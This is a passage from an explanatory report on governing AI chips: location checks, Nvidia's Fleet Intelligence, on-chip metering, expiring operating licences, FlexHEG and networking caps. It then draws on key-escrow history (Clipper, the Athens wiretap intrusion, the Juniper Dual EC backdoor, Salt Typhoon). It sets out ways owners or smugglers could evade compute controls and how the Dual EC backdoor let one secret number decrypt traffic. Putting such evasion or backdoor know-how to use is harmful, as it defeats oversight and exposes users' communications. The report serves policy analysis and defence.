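The best-documented results on distance come from research on ordinary machines on the internet. *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a 2022 study in which Kohls and Diaz located machines in Europe with a median error under 100 km, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500. It also cites Sheng and colleagues, who reached similar precision in the United States in 2024 with 450 landmarks. Europe and the United States have dense networks, so results could be worse along the smuggling routes of Southeast Asia. According to the outline, accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

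Supporters of the Act quote figures close to these. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims about 50 miles (80 km). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that also backs the Act, gives a median error of about 60 miles (97 km) and considers this enough to identify a chip's country with almost perfect accuracy. That is plausible for a chip in the middle of Malaysia but doubtful for one in Seoul, which is about 50 km from North Korea, because half of the estimates would be off by more than 97 km.

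Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives a better figure, about 20 miles (32 km) at best. It took the figure from the website Tech Times, which attributed it to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). This does not contradict the supporters' median, since "at best" refers to favourable conditions and a median to the ordinary case. It leaves very little room for timing error, because an extra third of a millisecond in the round trip is enough to add 32 km.

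Even that precision would not distinguish between two data centres in the same district. Greater precision would still not show who is using a chip, because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet while the chip stays where it should be.

The cost looks modest by industry standards. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that a network would need 100 to 500 new landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It predicts that location checks will generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but says the debate has paid too little attention to the shortcomings.

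### What Nvidia's own tool collects

Nvidia already offers customers free software, called Fleet Intelligence, that reports on chips in the field. It announced the software in December 2025 and decided a year later to make it mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia chips, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia says the software is for "inventory, integrity, and health monitoring", which a data-centre manager would want.

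The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. It runs alongside the server's other software, outside the AI chip. Nvidia (2026) has published the agent's source code, so customers can read what it does. The agent collects readings from the chips and the rest of the machine and sends them to an Nvidia service. Nvidia analyses them for errors and shows the customer the results on a dashboard, with alerts when, for instance, a chip gets too hot.

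Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data item by item, with a reason for each. The agent records some details once per machine, or whenever they change:

- the server's name, its permanent identifier and the time it last started;
- its private and public internet addresses;
- the model, serial number and firmware version of each AI chip;
- the processor, disks, operating system and drivers.

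Fleet Intelligence also takes repeated readings of clock speed, memory in use, memory faults, and slowdowns from heat or lack of power, among other things. A landmark server records which chip replied and how quickly, while Fleet Intelligence also lets Nvidia track how hard each chip is working. In the terms of the comparison with Clipper, the listed items are all facts about use, and none is the content of a customer's work.

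The list of machine details does not include geographical position. The closest entry is the public internet address, which Nvidia says it collects for auditing and for tracing access from outside. This address often indicates a country, but it belongs to the network connection, so traffic relayed through a server in Singapore will carry a Singapore address. The dashboard also groups machines into "compute zones" that share a physical or cloud location. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says that machines start out unassigned and the customer puts them into zones, so a zone records where the customer says a machine is. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia has confirmed the tool could indicate which country a chip is in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

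The agent can also request signed proof of a chip's identity and firmware state. This attestation makes it harder to pass off one chip as another, but the signature alone doesn't show where the chip is. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* lists Hopper, the H100's generation, among those the service can monitor, but Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports attestation only on the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The prototype showed that the H100 can sign a challenge, so this seems to be a limit of the service more than of the chip.

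Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, a guide from a cloud software company, describes the agent as read-only, meaning that it collects data but does not change the server's configuration. However, the commands in Nvidia's *Usage* run the agent with administrator rights, and a modified version with those rights could do much more. Customers can protect themselves by inspecting the code and choosing which version to install. A customer who can refuse the software can also switch it off, which reassures honest owners but makes the agent less useful against smuggling.

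### Inspections, inventories and certificates

CSET compared in-person inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, timing, and guesses based on a chip's network connections. CSET asked whether each check was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timing-based geolocation and in-person inspections met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, as its documentation describes it, looks closest to inventory software.

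An inspector on site can check things that timing cannot reveal, such as whether the racks belong to the company that bought them. But visits are expensive, and BIS has a small budget for monitoring a worldwide trade. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve site visits for high-risk exports and for following up suspicious readings. Video is cheaper, but they warn that the people on site can stage it or fake it with AI.

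Delay-based checks cannot locate a chip while it is packed in a crate, because the chip cannot respond. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that the Act does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. Avellar and Grunewald partly agree about movement, since a delay-based check reveals little during shipping and storage. Smugglers often operate at that stage. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them on to China and disappears.

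A chip on that route may never respond to a landmark. A missing response is informative only if someone knows that the chip exists and where it should be by now, so the timing system also needs a register of chips. CSET recommends that a single body keep track of each chip's intended location, even when the chip changes owners, and that an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers. Otherwise each new owner would be responsible for reporting its own violations.

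Under company certification, the owner or exporter declares that the chips are where the licence requires, and the authorities keep the declaration on file. This costs little and needs no connection to the chip, and BIS already learns of some violations from companies that report themselves. But a shell company will sign a false declaration if it has to. An outside auditor would make the declaration more reliable, though Avellar and Grunewald note that the United States has no system for accrediting such auditors.

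Some data centres are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet, usually for security. No landmark server can reach a chip there, and opening a connection for the location check would undo that protection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the Act does not require any particular technology and would let such sites use periodic on-site audits. An auditor could bring a laptop and have each chip sign a random number on the spot, which would catch a relabelled or empty box. This would be stronger evidence than a reading from a distant server, but only of where the chip was on the day of the visit.

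## How would on-chip monitoring and remote disablement work?

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but not what it is computing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence reports how heavily a chip is being used, but it relies on a program that runs on the customer's server and that the customer can alter or switch off. On-chip monitoring would take the measurement inside the chip and have the chip sign the result. Remote disablement would let someone other than the owner decide whether the chip keeps running.

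### From start-up to a signed usage record

On-chip monitoring adds a meter to remote attestation. After the root of trust checks the firmware at start-up, the meter measures the chip's work by counting, for example, arithmetic operations or clock cycles (the ticks that pace the chip's circuits). At the end of a reporting period, the chip uses its secret key to sign a record containing its identity and the count. A verifier, such as a regulator or an auditor, then uses a matching public key to confirm that the record came from that chip, as O'Gara and colleagues describe. The public key can check the chip's signatures but can't make them.

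The signature doesn't prove that the count is right. An owner who loaded altered firmware could have the chip count only every second operation and sign the halved total. The verifier therefore also needs attestation of the firmware, and should accept counts only from versions known to measure correctly. As in the location check, a fresh random number in each request keeps the owner from submitting an old record from a month of low use.

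Some of the counting circuitry already exists. Ansari lists counters on Nvidia's H100 for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed meters against an owner who wants to cheat.

### Adding up 10,000 chips

In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Another order revoked it in January 2025, but 10^26 is still a convenient figure for showing what we can learn from a usage record.

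Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Training commonly uses 16-bit numbers, which run at about half that speed, or 10^15 operations per second. The chips also spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40 per cent of that.

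10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 289 days

With 100,000 chips the same training run would take 29 days, and a single chip would need almost 8,000 years.

Each of the 10,000 chips performs 10^22 operations. A chip that spent the same 289 days on hundreds of small, unrelated jobs could produce an identical record. The verifier can't tell the two cases apart without knowing which chips worked together.

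One way round this is to account for all the chips in a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an owner could document enough legitimate work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. In its example, 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and the run needs about 69 million if the chips work at 40 per cent of their top speed. But the verifier can't be sure that they wouldn't work faster. At full speed 28 million chip-hours would be enough, so the owner would have to account for about 60 million before the verifier could rule out the run.

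*Technical Options* describes a more precise method, which attaches a log to the data as it moves between chips, with a separate entry for each chip's operations. This prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back. A's log then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. If the data carried only a running total, it would return to A marked 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. When two logs give different figures for the same chip, the receiver keeps the higher one. A log covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

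A developer could still evade the count by stopping just below the limit, saving the partly trained model, and loading it again as ordinary training data with no computation behind it. *Technical Options* suggests that an auditor could vouch for incoming data, or that the system could delay large amounts of it for a few months. With a three-month delay, a developer trying to reach 10^27 operations through ten runs of 10^26 would spend more than two years waiting.

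### What the records give away

Most of these records need not expose a model or its training data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes signed "receipts" that chips could combine before anything leaves the data centre. Detailed receipts would show how many operations each chip contributed to a model. The combined receipt might state only that the total was below a limit, without giving the total or the number of chips. Other receipts could confirm how many chips were connected, or that a set of chips did no AI work in a given month.

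A chip can also record a fingerprint of a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. This fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from all the weights. Any change to the weights changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. In one scheme, the chip would hash snapshots of its memory at random moments and store the hashes. If an auditor later had questions, the developer would produce the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the model got from one snapshot to the next. The snapshots must match the stored hashes.

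This audit would expose the information that the hashes kept secret. The auditor could repeat parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". *Technical Options* also suggests keeping the logs on site and opening them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or releasing them after a delay, so that they no longer contain the developer's latest secrets.

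Even records without content can be informative. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, although nobody was trying to fool them. An hourly record could therefore show a competitor when a company started and finished a large training run, while a monthly total would reveal much less. A hash of the weights also reveals something, since anyone with a stolen copy could use it to confirm that the copy is genuine. Clipper had a similar side channel, since anyone with just the family key could identify the chip behind a call.

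The records also omit much of what a regulator would like to know. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, points out that attestation can show which model ran and how much computation it used, but not whether the result was harmful. Petrie and colleagues add that a chip can't detect who ultimately benefits from its computations.

### A licence that runs out

An operating licence is a small digital file, unrelated to the export licence that a company gets from BIS. A regulator or manufacturer signs it with a secret key, and the chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip makes three checks when a licence arrives:

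- The signature must be valid, which rules out forgeries.
- The device number must match the chip's own, so an owner can't copy one licence onto a thousand chips.
- The licence number must be higher than that of the last licence the chip used, so an owner can't use an old one again.

The chip then counts down to the licence's expiry. Counting time requires a secure clock that the owner can't set back. The chip can instead count clock cycles or operations, but an owner could then leave it idle and save the allowance for use later, perhaps after selling the chip to a smuggler.

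When the licence lapses, the chip stops or slows down. Ansari mentions a RAND design in which the chip runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 79 years to reach 10^26 operations. Companies already sell hardware with comparable restrictions. Intel charges customers for licences that unlock chip functions. Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards to keep them available for gamers, according to *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research.

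A chip could also slow down by degrees. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, by restricting its cache, which stores recently used data close to the processing circuits. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of a prompt by up to 80 per cent, and making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the writing of the answer by about as much. Each restriction had little effect on the other task, so an authority could choose which to slow. They simulated models in use, not in training. Their aim was to restrain AI models that misbehave, but a lapsed licence could in principle trigger the same restrictions.

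### Why expiry works better than a stop command

A signed shutdown command might stop a chip sooner than an expiring licence would, but the owner controls the cables into the building and can block the command. A chip with an expiring licence stops working unless the owner lets the renewal message in. Petrie and colleagues therefore call expiry "the only reliable way" to build a remote off switch.

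Clipper depended on the same principle, since users had to supply a LEAF to make the chip work. But the LEAF's checksum was short enough for Blaze to find a match by trial and error. A licence would carry a full digital signature, which nobody could realistically guess, so someone trying to cheat would more likely try to steal the signing key or tamper with the chip.

Licence expiry also works without an internet connection. An owner could carry licences into an air-gapped data centre on a memory stick, or receive them through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in but not out.

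The main difficulty is choosing how long a licence should last. Suppose licences last 30 days, each chip fetches a new one when 10 days remain, and the chips' renewal dates are spread evenly. At any moment, a chip has between 10 and 30 days left on its licence. If the authority learns that a smuggler has 1,000 chips and refuses to renew their licences, those chips will keep running for 20 days on average.

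If the licence server breaks down, no chips stop for the first 10 days, because every licence is still valid. After 15 days a quarter of all licensed chips have stopped, and after 30 days all of them have, including those of owners who did nothing wrong. Large training runs could be disrupted sooner, because their chips work in step and losing a few can delay the rest.

| Licence lasts | Chip renews with | A smuggler's chips keep running for | Longest outage that stops no chips | Outage that stops every chip |
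|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours left | 12 to 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 30 days | 10 days left | 10 to 30 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 30 days left | 30 to 90 days | 30 days | 90 days |

If a licence lets honest owners keep using their chips through an outage of a given length, it also lets a smuggler use chips for at least that long. Backup servers would make outages rarer but would not remove this trade-off. But because each licence is for a particular chip, the authority could give long licences to trusted owners and short ones to shipments that look risky.

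Petrie and colleagues also suggest a baseline ruleset, under which a chip with a lapsed licence could still work in small clusters or run models that an authority had approved as safe. They compare this to a "bill of rights" for the owner. The guarantee makes flaws in the baseline hard to fix, because an owner who benefits from a flaw has no reason to install the correction, and the authority can't force the update without taking the guarantee away.

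A location check can also serve as an off switch. If a chip stops whenever it fails to confirm its location, whoever runs the landmark servers can disable it by not replying.

### Limits on chip-to-chip networking

Some proposals would leave each chip at full speed but prevent owners from combining too many of them. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. An H100's fast links carry 900 gigabytes per second, so sending the set takes less than a quarter of a second. Ansari describes an idea from BIS to cap traffic at 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group of chips, or pod. At that speed, the same transfer would take more than three minutes.

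Running a finished model needs much less outside traffic, because the prompts and answers are mostly text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a pod of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else. The owner could use the pod to answer customers' questions, but couldn't use it as part of a very large training run with ordinary methods.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In the fixed set, the manufacturer decides which chips belong to a pod, and those chips communicate at high speed only with one another. This is awkward in practice because chips in large clusters fail fairly often and need replacing. In the adjustable cap, each chip checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data and connects to only a limited number of them. A regulator can raise or lower that limit. Encryption could enforce either version, since a chip without the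 right key can't read what the others send. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would use roughly 3 per cent of the chip's computing capacity.

These limits are becoming less effective as training methods improve. Ansari cites companies that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one run, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can scale to the largest models, but a cap that prevents a big training run today may only slow one down a few years from now.

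### A guarded processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine metering, licences and networking rules in one device. A small secure computer, the guarantee processor, sits next to the AI chip, and a tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both. In the design that *Technical Options* examines most closely, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through a component that the guarantee processor can read. The verifier then has to trust the guarantee processor but not the AI chip. The guarantee processor's design would be public.

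Suppose several governments agree that nobody should train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The guarantee processor reads the logs attached to incoming data, adds the work of its own chip, and blocks the next step if that step would take the total over the limit. It can do this without sending anyone information about the model. Owners could instead use the device only to prove what they have done, or to commit themselves to a rule for a fixed period that they can't cut short.

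The enclosure protects the processor from the chip's owner. It might contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if somebody cuts or drills through it. The device would then erase its secret keys and, in some versions, burn out tiny fuses so that the AI chip never works again. Petrie and colleagues would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Cooling complicates the enclosure's design because recent AI chips give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape without leaving an opening for tools.

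The computer scientist David Dalrymple, who devised FlexHEG, originally imagined chips that would enforce agreed rules entirely by themselves, so that no authority needed to know who owned them or where they were. He and his co-authors now consider this infeasible, at least for early versions, because a chip can't detect malicious intent and nobody could justify complete trust in an untested enclosure. They expect that inspectors would sometimes have to visit, which would require a register of owners and locations.

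FlexHEG can also be used to disable chips remotely. To keep the rules current, the guarantee processor might require a signed update every three months and block the chip if none arrives. Whoever signs the updates could then change what the chip is allowed to do, or disable it by withholding them.

### Approval by several parties

One safeguard is to require signatures from several parties. *Technical Options* describes a procedure in which the chip holds a list of n authorised signers and installs new rules only if the update has valid signatures from at least k different signers on the list. Any n − k + 1 signers can block an update by withholding their signatures. If k is 3 and n is 5, for example, any three signers can change the rules and any three can block a change.

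Clipper also divided control between its two escrow agents, but the parts of a unit key had to be combined in one machine. Separate signatures never have to be combined into a master key, so the signers can keep their signing keys in different countries.

A high signature threshold protects owners from bad updates, but it makes licences riskier for them. A chip keeps its old rules if an update gets too few signatures, whereas it stops working if a licence does. If all five governments had to sign every licence, any one of them could shut down every chip. Petrie and colleagues also consider licences that need a signature from only one of the five. All five would then have to refuse before a chip stopped, but a smuggler would need only one friendly government. They leave open which arrangement countries would accept.

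### What exists today

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term (needs engineering but no basic research), requires R&D (plausible but without a working prototype), and speculative. It rates none of the on-chip mechanisms described above as currently deployable. Some get two ratings, because a version that works when the chip's owner cooperates may not withstand a hostile owner.

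| Mechanism | What exists | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of firmware | On sale in the H100 | Near-term; requires R&D against hostile owners |
| Metering on the chip | Debugging counters in the H100 | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training from saved weights | Published protocols | Requires R&D |
| Operating licences enforced by hardware | Commercial feature licences | Requires R&D |
| Networking limits | Cluster-management software | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
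| FlexHEG | An early prototype that measures power use | Requires R&D |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Designs on paper | Speculative |

Research published since then has not changed this picture much. Ma and colleagues have tested their circuits only in simulation, and they also describe enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals. The licence scheme in *Resourced Authority* exists only as a design. Attestation of large jobs may be further along than the table suggests. Nvidia's confidential computing shields a job from the machine's owner and attests to what is running. Petrie and colleagues reported in April 2025 that it did not yet cover work spread over several chips, but that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would.

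How soon the rest could arrive depends on whether it needs new chips. A basic operating licence might need only a firmware update, and CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends trying this first on exports to places with a high risk of smuggling. The report estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to add adequate protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, perhaps by replacing the network card.

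Controls built into the AI chip would take longer. One design, by James Petrie, scatters thousands of tiny off switches across the chip, each able to halt an essential circuit. Ten thousand switches of 40,000 transistors each would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari doubts that such small circuits leave room for proper defences. *Technical Options* estimates that adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If work started at the end of 2026, the older chips would therefore stop being useful for those models between 2030 and late 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise expects older chips to keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

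Some of the plainest warnings come from researchers who favour governing AI through its hardware. Ansari quotes three co-written by Lennart Heim, a specialist in computing power and AI policy. Heim and colleagues wrote that verifying the details of a customer's work was "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". In a 2024 study, Sastry, Heim and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield warned that intrusive measures "risk infringing on civil liberties", and that central control of computing power could entrench those who already have the most of it.

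## Can outsiders take over a control built for the authorities?

Reber's warning about single points of failure is an old one in cryptography. In May 1997, while the Clinton administration was promoting key recovery, eleven specialists, including Blaze, made the argument in full in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They set aside the details of particular schemes and examined what any scheme would need to give the police what they wanted. In 2015 all eleven and four new colleagues wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, which applied the argument to smartphones and messaging apps.

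### Keys that must be both secret and within reach

The police wanted to read messages without the user noticing, and US regulations gave a recovery agent, the office or company that stored the keys, two hours to answer a request at any time of day. Someone would therefore have to keep highly sensitive keys within reach at all times. Security engineers normally protect such a key by storing it offline or dividing it among several people, but Abelson and colleagues argued in 2015 that the need for quick access made both impractical. Dividing a key also at least doubles the agents' costs, according to the 1997 report, and the agents still have to reassemble it, which gives a thief another place to attack.

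A store of keys also attracts more capable attackers. One stolen key might open much or all of a company's data, so an attacker could justify spending far more to break into the agent holding the keys than to attack any single customer. In many schemes, each message would carry a pointer to where its key was held, which would guide criminals as well as the police. The 2015 report cites the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, where many US agencies lost sensitive data because they all relied on one agency with poor security.

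Stored keys also undo a protection called forward secrecy. Two devices with forward secrecy agree on a new key for each conversation and destroy it afterwards. If a thief breaks into a phone after 1,000 calls, the thief may be able to listen to the next call, but the keys to the first 1,000 no longer exist. Under escrow, someone has to keep the means of recovering all 1,000 keys in case the police ask for them. A thief who recorded the calls and later steals the escrow key can listen to all of them. With modern encryption the thief could also forge messages, because the same temporary key often both hides a message and proves who sent it.

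The last argument is about complexity. In 1997 there were over 800 encryption products and more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone. For each request, an agent would have to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, and deliver the right key to the right person. Abelson and colleagues thought that mistakes and fraudulent requests were inevitable at that scale. Even ordinary encryption software goes wrong. Heartbleed, a bug caused by one missing check in a widely used program, went unnoticed for two years and left 17 per cent of websites open to data theft.

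### Asking for a specification

In 2015 Abelson and colleagues also complained that they had nothing definite to analyse. Comey had asked for a front door, and David Cameron, the British prime minister, had said that no message should be beyond the reach of a warrant, but neither had described a system. The group wanted anyone proposing a mandate to publish concrete technical requirements first, so that engineers and the public could look for weaknesses and hidden costs. It said legislators should reject any proposal that lacked such requirements. Its questions included who would test the products, who would pay if the mechanism leaked everyone's data, and what would end the programme.

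Opponents could use this demand to delay a decision forever, since they can always ask for more detail. But Clipper's flaws were in details such as the length of a checksum, which nobody could have found from a general argument for wiretaps. Publication also doesn't ensure that flaws are found quickly. The report mentions a security protocol published in 1978 whose flaw went unnoticed for 17 years.

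The Chip Security Act alone would not satisfy this demand, because it specifies what a mechanism must achieve but not which technology to use. Critics can examine the published outlines for timing checks and FlexHEG, but they can't judge how secure "a chip security mechanism" is until somebody chooses one.

### Athens, 2004–05

The best-documented takeover of an official access system happened at Vodafone Greece. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs it from technical documents and testimony to the Greek parliament.

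The Swedish company Ericsson supplied Vodafone's telephone exchanges. Its wiretapping software had two parts. One part, inside the exchange, copied tapped calls and sent the copies to the police. The other was a management program in which staff entered each court-approved wiretap. An auditor could compare the program's list with the taps running in the exchange, and any tap missing from the list was probably illegal. A software upgrade in January 2003 gave Vodafone the copying function, but the company had not bought the management program, so it had no means of auditing the taps.

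Between 4 and 10 August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software in three exchanges. The software switched on the copying function directly and sent the calls and the callers' locations to mobile phones that the intruders controlled. It hid itself from the exchanges' lists of running programs. The intruders tapped about 100 phones, including those of Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior military officers, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

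On 24 January 2005, the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated the errors, found the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of unauthorised code, and told Vodafone on 4 March. Vodafone's chief executive ordered the code's removal four days later, which probably alerted the intruders. By this timeline the software was in place for about seven months, though Abelson and colleagues say the wiretapping lasted ten. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. The 2015 report still described the culprits as unknown.

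Mobile calls of that era were encrypted over the radio link but not inside the phone company's network, so the intruders could copy them at the exchange without breaking any encryption. Programmers this skilled might have managed without Ericsson's copying function, but having it already in the exchange saved them a lot of work. In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis reports that Blaze took the case as evidence that built-in wiretapping interfaces invite abuse, and that Steven Bellovin, who co-wrote the 1997 and 2015 reports with Blaze, agreed but also stressed the importance of keeping logs. Vodafone's equipment was not unusually bad. According to *Keys Under Doormats*, when the NSA tested telephone switches built to comply with wiretapping laws, it found security problems in every one submitted.

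### Juniper, 2008–15

The American company Juniper Networks sold NetScreen devices, which create encrypted connections called virtual private networks (VPNs), for example between a company's offices. The devices made their encryption keys with a random-number generator, so anyone who could predict its output could work out the keys.

From 2008 Juniper used Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA. Dual EC works with points on a curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but recovering that number from the result is practically impossible. The generator has two fixed public points, P and Q, and a secret number, s. At each step, it multiplies Q by s and releases most of the resulting point's first coordinate as its random output. It then multiplies P by s, and the first coordinate of that point becomes the next s.

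Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. This person sees an output, works out the point sQ, and multiplies it by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

Juniper's devices used Dual EC, a random number generator built on two points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Whoever chooses Q can do it in a way that reveals d, the number by which Q must be multiplied to get P. Nobody else can calculate d from P and Q. The generator's output comes from the x-coordinate of another point on the curve. Juniper's devices revealed 30 of the coordinate's 32 bytes, so an attacker had only 2^16, or 65,536, possibilities to try for the rest. An attacker who recovers that point and knows d can multiply the two to get the generator's next secret number, and then predict everything it will produce from then on.

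Juniper used its own Q and said in 2013 that its products were safe, because Dual EC only supplied starting values to a second generator. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that a programming error stopped the second generator from ever running. They also found that in 2012 an intruder had changed Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. Juniper unknowingly shipped the intruder's version to customers, including the US government, until it announced the problem on 17 December 2015. To confirm the attack worked, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted its connections from recorded traffic.

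Juniper's case involved weakened encryption, with no official access system. The cipher was sound, but its keys were predictable. Checkoway and colleagues still call the result "in effect an exceptional access system", because one secret number, d, was enough to decrypt everyone's connections. Nobody outside Juniper knows how the company chose its original Q or whether anyone had the matching d. It is also not publicly known whose traffic the intruders read.

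They draw a lesson that the 1997 report missed. People had worried that thieves would steal the authorities' key, but Juniper's intruder didn't need that key because the intruder changed the lock to fit a new one. The change was tiny, and testing could not reveal it because the output still looked random. Adding an access mechanism to a product that had none would usually take much larger changes, which reviewers would be more likely to notice.

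### Salt Typhoon, 2024–26

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state. It has been active since at least 2019 and has stolen wiretap data, among other things, according to *Inside Salt Typhoon* (2025), a study by the security company DomainTools. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the wiretap connection in October 2024. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the story, *China's Salt Typhoon Hacked AT&T, Verizon*, the group had entered the networks of several large American carriers and might have compromised their systems for court-ordered wiretaps.

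In a joint statement that November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. In December a senior FBI official said that the wiretap systems were one target among several and that the group's aims were "much broader", according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024). By the end of that month the White House had counted nine American telecommunications companies and dozens of countries among the victims, according to Fortune (2024).

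An FBI cyber official said in February 2026 that the threat from Salt Typhoon was still very much ongoing (Johnson 2026, *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are still very much ongoing*). In August *Stranger Pings* (2026), by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that three Chinese state-owned carriers remained deeply embedded in the American internet after regulators had denied or revoked their telephone licences. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, adds that one carrier's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. In November Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, revealed that the government had been warned four years earlier of "perilous" weaknesses in the national networks. The warning was in a report that the government's cyber agency had withheld, according to iTnews'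 *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

The Salt Typhoon hackers reached an official access system, but that does not show they got in through it. The networks had general weaknesses, so the hackers would probably have obtained the call records even without that system. Athens is a stronger example for opponents of exceptional access, because the intruders there used the wiretapping function itself.

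Salt Typhoon is better evidence that foreign spies value the records an access system creates. A list of wiretaps can tell an intelligence service which of its agents the police have discovered. Abelson and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Chinese hackers broke into Google and read its database of surveillance targets, presumably for that reason.

### Opening phones already in police hands

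The most serious replies to the two reports leave out intercepted calls and focus on phones that the police have seized. Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, presented a detailed design in 2018. Each phone would encrypt its passcode with the manufacturer's public key and store the result. Police with a warrant and the phone would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it with a private key kept in a vault. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently freeze it, so the police couldn't alter its contents and the owner would know that someone had opened it.

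Ozzie argued that phone makers already protect a key of similar value, the one that signs their software updates. Critics replied that a company signs updates only occasionally, whereas unlocking requests would arrive every day from police forces around the world, and many more people would therefore handle the key or have a chance to misuse it. The 2015 report had already raised the questions of how a manufacturer could recognise thousands of agencies, or confirm that an agency lawfully held the phone it was asking about.

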